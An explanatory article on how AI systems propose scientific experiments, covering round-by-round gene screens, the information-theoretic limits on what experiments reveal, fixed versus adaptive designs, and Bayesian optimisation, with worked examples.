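# AI-Proposed Experiments in Scientific Discovery: First Proposals, Learning from Results, and the Pace of Physical Work

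## What does the argument about first experiments claim?

AI systems trained on much of the scientific literature can propose experiments that a specialist would find plausible. Many of these systems are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and they produce a proposal in minutes. Researchers disagree about how much this speeds up discovery. A common argument is that fast proposals do little by themselves, because most of what a project has to learn comes from later experiments. Somebody must choose those experiments in light of earlier results, and physical experiments take days or months no matter how quickly they were proposed.

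### A search for genes, round by round

T cells, a type of white blood cell, release signalling proteins in response to infection. Suppose a laboratory wants to know which genes control how much of one such protein, interferon-gamma, the cells make. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes. The laboratory can use CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen genes, to reduce a gene's activity and then measure whether the cells' output changes. A gene counts as a hit if reducing its activity shifts the output past a set threshold.

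Hits are rare in searches of this kind. Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *CRISPR activation and interference screens decode stimulation responses*, ran several across the whole genome in human T cells. For one of them, BioGRID's *CRISPR Screen Dataset*, a public database record, lists 226 hits among 18,939 genes, or about one in 84. That screen could cover the whole genome because the altered cells were in a single pool. Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, point out that exhaustive testing often isn't feasible when the question needs a richer biological model, or a measurement that a laboratory cannot take on many genes at once. Researchers may then have the budget to test only a few hundred genes, and must choose which ones.

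In *BioDiscoveryAgent*, Roohani, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a language model to choose 640 genes in five rounds of 128, giving it the results of each round before the next. They looked up each result in data from past screens, including those of Schmidt and colleagues, rather than running new experiments on cells.

A live version of the search would repeat the same steps. The model proposes 128 genes, and the laboratory turns each one down in separate cells and measures the protein. A person or a program then interprets the measurements, judging which genes are hits, which readings are probably noise, and what the hits have in common. That interpretation informs the choice of the next 128. This cycle is called the experiment loop. One pass through it is a round, and the genes that the laboratory tests side by side within a round are a batch. Nobody sees any of a batch's results until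 the whole batch has been chosen, so one gene's result can't inform the choice of another in the same batch.

Before the first round the experimenter already believes something, and those beliefs, written as probabilities, are the prior. Take an invented example. Forty genes form a pathway, a group whose products work together, and the literature suggests a 10% chance that this pathway controls interferon-gamma. If it does, half of its genes are hits; if it does not, 1% are. The prior chance that any given gene in the pathway is a hit is then about 6%. Now the laboratory tests one of the forty and finds a hit. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the pathway matters becomes

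$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 0.85,$$

and the chance for each of the 39 untested genes climbs above 40%. These updated beliefs are the posterior, and they serve as the prior for the next round. A miss would have cut the pathway's probability to about 5%, and the next batch should then look mostly elsewhere.

A laboratory uses a fixed design if it picks all 640 genes at the start, and an adaptive design if it picks 128, looks at the results and picks again. The adaptive design takes longer. The BioGRID record lists a duration of six days for its screen. At six days a round, the fixed design takes 6 days and five adaptive rounds take 30. Testing the genes one by one, to use every earlier result in each choice, would take more than ten years. Extra rounds also cost money and introduce unwanted variation between experiments, which is why Roohani and colleagues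 mostly kept to five.

### Four claims that can fail separately

The argument is usually made in one breath, but it contains four claims:

1. One experiment can tell only so much.
2. Later experiments should depend on earlier results.
3. An AI's reading helps most in the first round.
4. Physical rounds set the pace.

One experiment has limited reach in the gene search. A batch of 128 leaves more than 18,800 genes untested, and provides evidence about them only through inferences like the one about the pathway. Statisticians measure this limit by the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty expected from an experiment. But when a question has only two plausible answers, a single experiment can do a great deal to resolve it. *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964) describes how physicists tested whether certain particle reactions conserve mirror symmetry. Three of them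 thought of an experiment over supper, had rearranged the apparatus by midnight, and by 4 a.m. saw the predicted signal, which showed that the reactions do not conserve mirror symmetry.

The case for basing later experiments on earlier results depends on whether one result provides information about other candidates and whether the laboratory could test them all. Schmidt and colleagues used a fixed design for their screens, testing every gene in the library at once. They still ran further experiments on key hits, which they could not have identified beforehand.

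Edwards and colleagues provide a rare direct measure of how much seeing earlier results improves the choice of later experiments. They trained a model called AssayFormer on 1,349 past screens to adjust its choices as results come in, then replayed a search for genes that affect NF-κB, a protein complex involved in inflammation. The screen had 169 hits. After testing 300 genes and finding 24 hits, the model chose its fourth batch of 100 twice, once without seeing the results so far and once with them. It found 7 hits without the results and 11 with them, while a random batch would have contained about one. In this example, which the paper presents as representative, the results helped a good deal, but what the model had learned from earlier screens helped more.

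The evidence that reading helps most at the start comes from the same kind of replay. Roohani and colleagues ran three versions of their agent on the interferon-gamma data, over 30 rounds of 32 genes. One version was given both the goal of the search and the results, one only the goal, and one only the results. Early on, the two versions with the goal did better, since they could draw on the literature about interferon-gamma. Later the version with only the results overtook the version with only the goal. The version with both did best.

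Newer language models show a similar curve. In the tests by Edwards and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found hits quickly in the early rounds, but its progress then levelled off. After ten rounds, Gemini alone had found 4.71 times as many hits as random choice would, and AssayFormer alone had found 4.83 times as many. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, they found 5.67 times as many.

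However, hiding the results from Gemini lowered its score only from 4.71 to 4.38, which suggests that it relied mostly on what it had read throughout all ten rounds. Either the literature stays useful for longer than the argument implies, or the model makes poor use of results. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) supports the second explanation, at least for earlier models, whose performance stayed the same when experimenters scrambled the results.

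The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists delays that faster reading would not shorten: cell lines have to grow, sequencing runs have to wait in a queue, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Some of Blekhman's other examples, such as the 12 to 18 months from submitting a grant proposal to receiving the award, are real delays but are outside the experiment loop. They don't recur with every round, and laboratory robots would not shorten them. The claim has clear exceptions in mathematics and computer science, where a computer can often do the checking.

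### How the claims fit together

A rough formula shows what the conclusion depends on. If a search needs $R$ rounds, and each round takes a time $c$ to choose the batch and a time $p$ to run it, the whole search takes

$$T = R \times (c + p).$$

If the gene search needs five rounds, each with one day to choose an experiment and six days to run it, it takes 35 days. A machine that chooses instantly cuts this to 30 days, and one that also chooses well enough to save a round cuts it to 24. The argument is strong against faster choices, because $p$ is usually much larger than $c$. It is weaker against better choices, which can reduce the number of rounds even when cells are slow. The main dispute is over how far $R$ can fall.

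How much a laboratory learns per month depends on three factors. Throughput is the number of experiments it completes. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight it draws from each result. Exploration quality is how informative its chosen experiments are. In the gene search, these correspond to the number of genes tested per week, how much a hit in one pathway reveals about the rest, and how good the list of 128 was. Reading provides a starting level of exploration quality, and careful reasoning can raise it further. But much of it depends on what researchers call taste, a feel for which experiments will be informative. People acquire taste mostly by doing experiments in a particular field, and it becomes outdated as the field changes. Even a flawless reasoner that knew everything in print would lack the facts that nobody has measured yet. The closest substitute for those measurements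 is a very accurate simulation, which doesn't exist for most of biology.

Another reason to want an AI inside the loop is that a model trained on existing data depends on the measurements that human scientists chose to make, and much of that data shows only correlations. Turning a gene down and observing the cell shows cause and effect. Running the experiment also produces a record of spoiled samples and failed attempts. Published tables mostly leave these out, and a newcomer to any laboratory spends months learning about them.

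### Who makes the argument

Some of the argument's most prominent advocates build AI scientists. The start-up Periodic Labs said in its 2025 launch statement that "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025). It plans to pair its AI with closed-loop laboratories, where software chooses experiments and machines run them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as machines that produce conjectures, says that refuting conjectures remains slow and costly, and concludes that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". Shetty, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, told Béchard, writing for *Scientific American*, that AI models alone "are not going to cut it" without laboratories to test their output.

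Ginkgo sells laboratory runs, so its view suits its business. Google DeepMind's view is more interesting because the company makes one of the best-known systems for generating hypotheses and could easily have claimed more for it, though it is also investing in automated laboratories. Blekhman is a sceptic responding to forecasts such as that of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Blekhman proposes faster grants, approvals and peer review, while the companies propose automated laboratories.

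These advocates don't all mean the same thing. Google DeepMind mostly describes AI producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* makes the same point and adds that clinical trials and peer review cannot easily keep up either. More laboratory benches would clear a backlog of untested ideas, because the ideas could all be tested at once. The claim that later experiments should depend on earlier results is stronger. It implies that nobody can think of some of the right experiments until other results come in, and extra benches help much less with that.

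This stronger version is older than language models. In 1964, the biophysicist Platt tried to explain why molecular biology and particle physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. *Strong Inference* credits a routine in which scientists devise several hypotheses, devise an experiment that will exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt compared this to climbing a tree in which the result at each fork decides the branch. First-year chemistry students do the same when they identify an unknown sample, using the colour that one reagent produces to choose the next. Platt thought there was "no faster method" of exploring the unknown, and wanted scientists to aim for a high rate of "information per unit time".

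The essay relies on examples to persuade, and all of them are successes. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment, notes that the essay was widely influential but also severely criticised for idealising the fields it praises and for flaws in its history and philosophy. The essay is better read as a clear early statement of the argument than as evidence for it.

Platt also recorded an early version of the opposing view. At a conference in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard told an audience of biologists to stop experimenting for a while and think. He said there were only about five ways in which cells could possibly make proteins, and a few experiments would tell them apart. The modern version of this view holds that a capable enough machine could learn far more from each result than human scientists do, and so would need far fewer experiments. Each round would take as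 long as ever, but there might be so few rounds that the delay hardly mattered.

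## Why can a series of experiments learn more than one well-chosen experiment?

Szilard's advice to think first and then run a few decisive experiments depends on how much a few experiments can reveal. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and signals, sets a limit on this regardless of the experimenter's skill. The limit explains why one experiment is often too few, but not why experiments should be run one after another, since a laboratory could run a hundred at once. There is a separate case for waiting between experiments, which is very strong for some problems, but for others there is no case for waiting.

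### Counting information in bits

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much uncertainty it removes on average. This measure suits experiments that people run "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

Lindley took the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If an experimenter gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a probability $p(\theta)$, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

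$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta)$$

bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A thousand equally likely hypotheses have $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, because it takes about ten halvings to get from a thousand down to one.

Now suppose the experimenter runs an experiment with design $\xi$ and sees the outcome $y$. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which has an entropy of its own. The expected information gain is the prior entropy minus the average posterior entropy, where the average runs over all the outcomes that might occur:

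$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\big].$$

The invented pathway from the gene search had a 10% chance of controlling interferon-gamma, which corresponds to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. If the laboratory tests one of the pathway's genes and gets a miss, the probability drops to 5% and the uncertainty to 0.30 bits. If it gets a hit, the probability rises to 85% and the uncertainty to 0.62 bits, because 85% is closer to an even chance than 10%. A hit has only a 6% chance, so the average uncertainty after the test is 0.32 bits and the expected information gain is 0.15 bits. Although a single result can increase uncertainty, the average over all possible results is never higher than the uncertainty before the experiment.

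Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula that starts from the outcome instead of the hypotheses. In terms of entropy it reads

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H[y \mid \xi] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid \theta, \xi]\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome beforehand. The second is the noise, or the uncertainty that would remain even if the experimenter knew the truth. A good experiment therefore has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict once the truth is known. In the game Twenty Questions, the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half and has a clear answer. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) note in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* that the answer to "Is it cute?" is ambiguous even when the object is known.

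Bits measure knowledge, which isn't always what a laboratory wants. If one gene has a 50% chance of being a hit and another has a 90% chance, an error-free test of the first yields one bit, while the same test of the second yields only 0.47 bits. A laboratory that wants a long list of hits should still test the second.

### The limit on one experiment

The noise term in the second formula can't be negative, so an experiment's expected information gain can't exceed the uncertainty of its outcome. A test with two possible outcomes has at most one bit of uncertainty, so it yields at most one bit of information on average, whatever it tests.

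A yes/no experiment yields at most one bit of information, which is enough for small questions. The physicists who tested mirror symmetry overnight had two possible answers to choose between, which is one bit at most. Szilard's five ways in which cells might make proteins come to 2.3 bits, so three clean yes/no experiments could tell them apart. The gene search is much larger. If every gene is equally likely to be a hit, the list of which 226 genes out of 18,939 are hits holds about 1,760 bits. A laboratory that tests 640 genes and records only "hit" or "miss" can gain at most 640 bits. No amount of reasoning could recover the full list from those results unless prior knowledge supplied the rest.

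Errors lower the limit further. If a yes/no test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the truth is, it yields at most

$$1 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.53$$

bits. To single out one of a thousand equally likely hypotheses, an experimenter needs about 10 bits and therefore at least 19 such tests. Engineers know the same formula as the capacity of a noisy communication line. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) makes the connection explicit by treating the hidden answer as a message and each test as one use of the line.

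In practice it takes more than 19 tests to be confident. Suppose the thousand hypotheses are positions along a line, and each test indicates whether the target lies to the left or right of a chosen point. The simplest way to cope with errors is to search by halving, repeat each test nine times and accept the majority result. That takes 90 tests for 99% confidence. A better method keeps a probability for every position, updates all of them after each result, and places the next test so that half of the probability lies on either side. If an early result was wrong, later results will contradict it and the probabilities will shift back. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) quotes a bound that Burnashev and Zigangirov proved in 1974 for a method of this sort. In this example, the bound is no more than about 37 tests on average.

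A more intelligent experimenter might reduce the number of tests from 90 to 37, but not below 19. Going below 19 requires starting with a better prior or finding a test whose outcome gives more information.

An experiment with more possible outcomes can have a much higher limit on what it teaches. A machine that reads 100 letters of DNA has $4^{100}$ possible outputs, or 200 bits, and an ordinary microscope image can carry millions of bits. Picking out one hypothesis in a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so in principle one photograph could provide far more than enough. The pooled screen in T cells got much of its power from having many possible outcomes.

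But the expected information gain can be lower than the limit, because the limit also counts variation in the outcome that has no bearing on the question. If the 100 letters come from a stretch of DNA that never varies, the experimenter could have predicted them and learns nothing. If two images differ because the cells settled in different places, the difference is noise, since it would be there whatever the answer to the question was.

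Even among relevant bits of information, some are more useful than others. In *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem*, Zhou and Hero (2019) consider a search for an unknown number written in binary. Asking about the first digit can remove as much entropy as asking about a much later one, but the first digit shows which half of the range the number is in, while the later digit hardly helps to locate it.

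### How information adds up

Over a series of experiments, expected gains add. Write $h_{t-1}$ for the designs and results of all the experiments before number $t$. The total expected gain from $T$ experiments is then

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EIG}(\xi_t \mid h_{t-1})\big].$$

The information gained from a series of experiments is the sum of the gains from each one, calculated from what the experimenter believes when that experiment starts. Mathematicians call this the chain rule for information.

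Twelve yes/no tests can yield up to 12 bits. The more they overlap, the less they yield, because a test adds nothing if the earlier results already imply its outcome. The chain rule holds for both fixed and adaptive designs, but in a fixed design the seventh experiment must be the same whatever the first six showed. An experimenter with an adaptive design can always ignore the results, so in theory the best adaptive design does at least as well as the best fixed design with the same number of tests. How much better it does varies from one problem to the next.

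The chain rule also shows why an experiment can be worth running even if it gives no information by itself. Suppose that untreated cells are equally likely to have a high or a low level of some protein, and that a drug is equally likely to switch the level or leave it alone. Measuring only the untreated cells gives no information about the drug. Measuring only the treated cells gives none either, because a high level could be a low one that switched or a high one that stayed. Together, the two measurements make a controlled comparison that shows whether the drug switches the level. In either order, the first measurement contributes 0 bits to the sum and the second contributes 1.

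An algorithm that looked only one experiment ahead would score both measurements at zero and might choose neither. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) shows that, in general, a plan that looks ahead over the whole series does better than either choosing every experiment at the start or choosing each one for its immediate gain.

### Twelve tests for one threshold

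The difference between fixed and adaptive designs is easy to calculate when the goal is to find a threshold. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of an antibiotic that stops a bacterium from growing. It picks a dose, adds it to a culture and looks for growth. Assume that the test is always accurate, that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, and that the laboratory can test at most 12 cultures.

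If it runs all 12 in one round, it can do no better than space the doses evenly. They cut the range into 13 intervals, and the results show which interval holds the threshold. If it runs two rounds of six, the first six doses cut the range into 7 intervals and the next six cut the right interval into 7 again, which makes 49. In general, $r$ rounds of $m$ tests distinguish

$$(m+1)^r$$

intervals.

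| Rounds | Cultures per round | Intervals distinguished | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 49 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 125 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 256 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 729 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 12.0 |

All six plans use 12 cultures, but the slowest locates the threshold 315 times as precisely as the fastest. In a single round, the 12 yes/no results can form only 13 patterns instead of 4,096, because if one dose stops the bacteria, every higher dose will too. Most of the cultures are far from the threshold, where their neighbours' results already imply their own. With more rounds, the laboratory can move its remaining cultures to the interval where the outcome is still in doubt, and if it tests one at a time, it gets a full bit of information from every culture.

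The threshold search needs some feedback, but only a little. The first extra round brings the largest proportional gain. Going from one round to two makes the answer nearly four times as precise, while going from two to three improves it by a factor of about two and a half. Bigger batches can also replace rounds. Distinguishing 4,096 intervals takes 4,095 cultures in one round, but only two rounds of 63 or three rounds of 15. If cultures are cheap and each round takes days, two rounds of 63 are a much better plan than twelve rounds of one.

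Computer scientists measure the advantage of adaptive over fixed designs by the adaptivity gap, which Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define as the ratio between the results of the best adaptive design and the best fixed design, in the worst case for a given class of problems. They use the problem of finding a threshold to show how large the gap can get. To locate a threshold exactly, a fixed design has to include the tests immediately next to it, and nobody knows in advance which those are. They prove that if there are $n$ possible tests, a fixed design that uses a quarter of them succeeds at most half the time. With a thousand possible doses, a fixed design of 250 cultures therefore has at best an even chance of finding the threshold, while halving the remaining range after each result always finds it with ten.

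### What a poor start costs

The first test matters little in this search. If the threshold could be at any of 1,024 positions, ten successive tests that each halve the possibilities will find it. Suppose a badly informed experimenter chooses a first dose that splits the positions one-eighth to seven-eighths. In the worst case, 896 positions remain and need ten more tests, for a total of 11 instead of 10. The mistake adds half a test on average, and even a first test that yields no information adds only one.

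A wasted round matters more when batches are larger. If the laboratory has two rounds of six experiments and wastes the first, it finishes with 7 intervals instead of 49. The gene search, with five rounds of 128, is closer to this situation because the laboratory spends a fifth of its budget before it sees any result.

Good prior knowledge helps much more than a good first question. If the literature reliably narrows the threshold to 16 of the 1,024 positions, the search needs four tests instead of ten, because reading has in effect supplied six of the ten bits. Reading can therefore contribute a lot even though a bad first test does little harm. Its contribution depends on how far it narrows the possibilities, which varies by question.

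### When one round is enough

Adaptive design has an advantage in the threshold search because of the kind of test available, not because of the limit on bits. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples is contaminated, and a test can detect the contamination in a mixture. If the samples are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary, an experimenter can make one mixture for each digit, using a little of every sample that has a 1 in that place. The experimenter can then test all ten mixtures at once, and the results give the binary digits of the contaminated sample's number. This fixed design uses ten tests, as many as an adaptive search by halving, but finishes in one round instead of ten.

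Kaspi, Shayevitz and Javidi (2016), in *Searching with Measurement Dependent Noise*, point out that, in general, a fixed search can find a target with the same number of queries as an adaptive one, and much faster because the queries run in parallel. This can also hold when some answers are wrong. Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012), in *Twenty questions with noise*, found two ways of questioning that both reduce entropy as much as possible on average. One chooses each question based on the previous answers, and the other uses a list fixed in advance.

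The antibiotic search can't use the same method. It would need, for example, a dose at which the culture grows only if the threshold is in an odd-numbered interval, and no single dose has that effect. Feedback is valuable in this search because each test shows only whether the threshold is above or below the dose tested.

Feedback also helps when testing many samples at once is noisier than testing a few. Every mixture in the fixed design contains 512 samples, which may dilute the contaminated one too much for the test to detect. An adaptive search starts with large mixtures but soon moves to small ones, in which the contamination is easier to detect. *Improved Target Acquisition Rates with Feedback Codes* (2017) analyses this kind of noise and shows that narrowing the search with feedback saves more measurements as the number of locations to search grows.

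At the other extreme, each test gives evidence about only one candidate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 unrelated compounds and can test only 100. Its best plan is to rank them by their prior chance of working and test the top 100. No result changes the order of the others, so ten rounds of ten would find the same hits as one round of 100. The choice of compounds depends only on the prior estimates, so an AI that has read widely can make its whole contribution before the first test. Waiting for results would help only if the laboratory wanted a single hit and could stop when it found one.

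Real gene searches fall between these extremes. Links between genes, like those in the invented pathway, are the main reason to spread 640 genes over five rounds instead of testing them all in one.

### Where feedback cannot reduce uncertainty

Feedback can be useless even when one measurement does provide evidence about another. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure a quantity, with a prior that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of variance $\tau^2$. Each measurement adds Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ measurements, the variance of the posterior is

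$$\frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

The measured values don't appear in this formula, so the experimenter can calculate the uncertainty of the final answer before starting. The same is true of more complicated linear models, such as a straight line through several points, if the noise is Gaussian and its size is known. Golovin and Krause use this property in planning a network of temperature sensors. The uncertainty about places without a sensor depends on where the sensors are and not on what they read, so the readings don't help decide where to put the next one.

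*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) applies the result to screening experiments, in which a laboratory varies many factors at once to find the few that matter. The paper splits the information from such an experiment into two parts, one about which factors matter and one about how large the effects are. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, feedback can't increase the second part, so any benefit from an adaptive design must come from finding out which factors matter.

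They tested this in simulations based on a real study of enzyme production by a fungus, with 15 factors of which about three mattered. They scored each method by its F1, which rewards finding the factors that matter and penalises naming ones that don't, with 1 for a perfect list. With only four experiments, the best fixed design scored 0.03 and their adaptive design scored 0.16. A simpler adaptive method, which discards unpromising factors in stages, scored 0.29. From ten experiments onwards, their adaptive design and the fixed one were statistically indistinguishable. With 16 experiments, the adaptive design scored 0.78 and the fixed one 0.80.

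A second set of simulations kept the number of experiments at 16 and varied the number of factors. Feedback made no measurable difference with up to 16 factors, and it helped only modestly when there were more factors than experiments. With 26 factors, the adaptive design scored 0.49 and the fixed design 0.45. False alarms made up 30% of the factors the adaptive design identified and 38% of those the fixed design identified. The simulated data came from the same statistical model that the designs assumed, so these results don't show how well either design would work if that model were wrong.

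### Problems with a small adaptivity gap

For one broad class of problems there is a proven limit on what feedback can add. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, consider an experimenter who can make a limited number of choices, each with an uncertain payoff that is independent of the others. They assume that an extra choice never does harm, and that it is worth less the more the experimenter already has. Mathematicians call this second property submodularity. Under these conditions the adaptivity gap is

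$$\frac{e}{e-1} \approx 1.58,$$

which means that the best fixed design always achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive design does.

Suppose a laboratory wants to grow crystals of 100 proteins. It can make 1,000 attempts, each with a one in ten chance of working. With a fixed design, it makes ten attempts at each protein and can expect to crystallise about 65. With an adaptive design, it moves on to the next protein as soon as it has a crystal, and can expect to crystallise about 96. Feedback helps by saving the attempts that the fixed design would spend on proteins that have already crystallised. A laboratory in a hurry might still reasonably choose the fixed design, because it can make all the attempts in one round.

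If the laboratory needed all 100 proteins, the adaptive design would take 1,000 attempts on average. A fixed design would need 88 attempts at each protein, or 8,800 in total, to have a 99% chance of getting them all. The limit that Asadpour and Nazerzadeh proved applies to getting as much as possible from a fixed number of experiments. It does not apply to finishing a job with as few experiments as possible, where Golovin and Krause found very large gaps between adaptive and fixed designs. It also does not apply if an extra choice can do harm, in which case the gap can be unlimited.

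Ideally, a laboratory would know how much it would gain from feedback before starting a slow series of rounds. In *Optimal experimental design*, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) call for ways to estimate this "benefit of feedback" in advance that need little computation, which they describe as an open research task. Without such methods, the experimenter has to judge from the structure of the problem, by asking whether results for some candidates would change the ranking of the others.

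### When the first experiment is decisive

In the threshold search, a poorly chosen first experiment wastes only one test, because the laboratory can always grow another culture. Other experiments cannot be repeated. A chemist may have a single fragment of a meteorite and a test that consumes it, or a space probe may fly past a planet only once. The chain rule still applies here, but the later terms in the sum may be small or missing because the first experiment has used up the sample or the opportunity.

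Expected information gain is a poor guide here, since it is an average. Suppose one experiment yields 10 bits half the time and fails the other half, while another always yields 4 bits. The risky one yields 5 bits on average, and over a hundred separate questions it would very probably come out ahead. With a single attempt, it has an even chance of leaving the experimenter with nothing. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk describe a criterion that allows for this by subtracting a penalty for variability:

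$$U(\xi) = \mathbb{E}[u] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[u].$$

Here $u$ is the information gained and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the experimenter wants to avoid risk. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the risky experiment scores $5 - 0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$ and the reliable one scores 4. Researchers have not yet used such measures widely in experimental design. A planned series can also end early, or lose some of its options when supplies or staff run short. An experimenter who expects this has good reason to run the most informative experiments first.

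The starting point matters even more when the experimenter's hypotheses leave out the truth, because further rounds may not correct the omission. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probabilities, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the results. Szilard's few experiments could have found the right mechanism only if it was one of the five on the list. A model that draws its hypotheses from the literature has the same weakness when the literature lacks the answer.

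An adaptive design can make the problem of faulty hypotheses worse, since it uses those hypotheses to choose what to measure. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who assumes that a response follows a straight line. Under that assumption, the most informative measurements are always at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. Suppose the experimenter is studying a vitamin that does good at moderate doses and harm at high ones, so the response rises and then falls. The responses at the two ends may be similar, in which case the experimenter will conclude that the dose makes no difference. Each further round adds measurements at the ends and makes the experimenter more confident in this wrong conclusion.

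A wrong assumption does less harm in the threshold search. Suppose the literature gave the wrong range of 16 positions, and the threshold is really above it. All four cultures will grow, and the search will end at the top of the range. If the experimenter then tests one dose just above the range, that culture will grow too, revealing the mistake. A search that ended in the middle of the range would not need this check, because the tests on either side would already have confirmed the answer.

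Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk discuss several ways to guard against a wrong model. The experimenter can add further unknowns to it, or choose a design that would still do well under the least favourable of several priors. The first method requires building a better model, and the second, in the version they describe, protects only against a wrong prior. A simpler precaution is to place some experiments at random or spread them across the range, even where the model predicts little gain. In a series, the experimenter can compare these results with the model after each round and revise the model before the next. In the vitamin study, a few measurements at a middle dose in the first round would have shown that the response was not a straight line.

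## How does a machine choose the next experiment?

An adaptive design needs a rule for using the results so far to choose the next experiment. When the goal is to find the best of many options, such as the temperature at which a reaction yields the most product, a common method is Bayesian optimisation, which suits slow, expensive tests. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem in materials research as having 5 to 15 adjustable variables. Each experiment can take days to weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars, so researchers explore less than 0.1% of the possibilities.

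### Bayesian optimisation

The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that predicts the result of every possible experiment from the results so far.
2. Read off the prediction $\mu(x)$ for each candidate experiment $x$, and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction.
3. Score every candidate with an acquisition rule.
4. Run the candidate with the highest score, add its result to the data and go back to step 1.

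The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that the results of similar experiments are correlated. A new result therefore shifts the predictions for similar experiments and makes them more certain, but has little effect on dissimilar ones. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends the method for problems with fewer than 20 variables. Yu and colleagues kept only the 20 most important of a reaction's 530 computed chemical features, because searching over all of them would be impractical.

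The acquisition rule has to balance exploitation, which means testing where the prediction is good, against exploration, which means testing where the prediction is uncertain. The simplest rule is the upper confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x).$$

The experimenter chooses $\beta$, and a larger value favours exploration. Another common rule is expected improvement. If $f^*$ is the best result so far and $f(x)$ is the unknown result of experiment $x$, then

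$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, f(x) - f^*)\big] = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - f^*}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. A result worse than $f^*$ counts as zero and not as a loss, because the experimenter can always go back to the best option found so far. Uncertainty therefore raises the score, and a candidate can be worth testing even if it will probably disappoint.

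The candidate with the highest score may be impossible to make. Yu and colleagues describe AntBO, an antibody design system that searches only sequences similar to known antibodies that are practical to develop.

### Two rounds of a temperature search

Suppose a chemist can run a reaction at nine temperatures from 40 to 120 °C and wants the highest yield. Before any tests, the chemist expects a yield of 40% at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The correlation between the yields at two temperatures is 0.8 if they are 10 °C apart, 0.64 if they are 20 °C apart, and so on. Two starting runs, which measure the yield exactly, give 30% at 40 °C and 60% at 80 °C.

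The table shows the surrogate's predictions, plus or minus one standard deviation, and the expected improvement in percentage points.

| Temperature (°C) | Prediction before round 1 | Expected improvement | Prediction before round 2 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | tested: 30 | – | tested: 30 | – |
| 50 | 37 ± 11 | 0.1 | 37 ± 11 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 45 ± 13 | 0.7 | 45 ± 13 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 52 ± 11 | 1.6 | 52 ± 11 | **1.6** |
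| 80 | tested: 60 | – | tested: 60 | – |
| 90 | 56 ± 12 | 3.1 | 52 ± 9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 53 ± 15 | **3.2** | tested: 45 | – |
| 110 | 50 ± 17 | 3.1 | 44 ± 12 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 48 ± 18 | 2.8 | 43 ± 15 | 1.1 |

In round 1, expected improvement is highest at 100 °C, even though the predicted yield is higher at 90 °C, because the yield at 100 °C is less certain. The upper confidence bound is highest at 90 °C with $\beta = 0.5$, at 100 °C with $\beta = 1$ and at 120 °C with $\beta = 2$.

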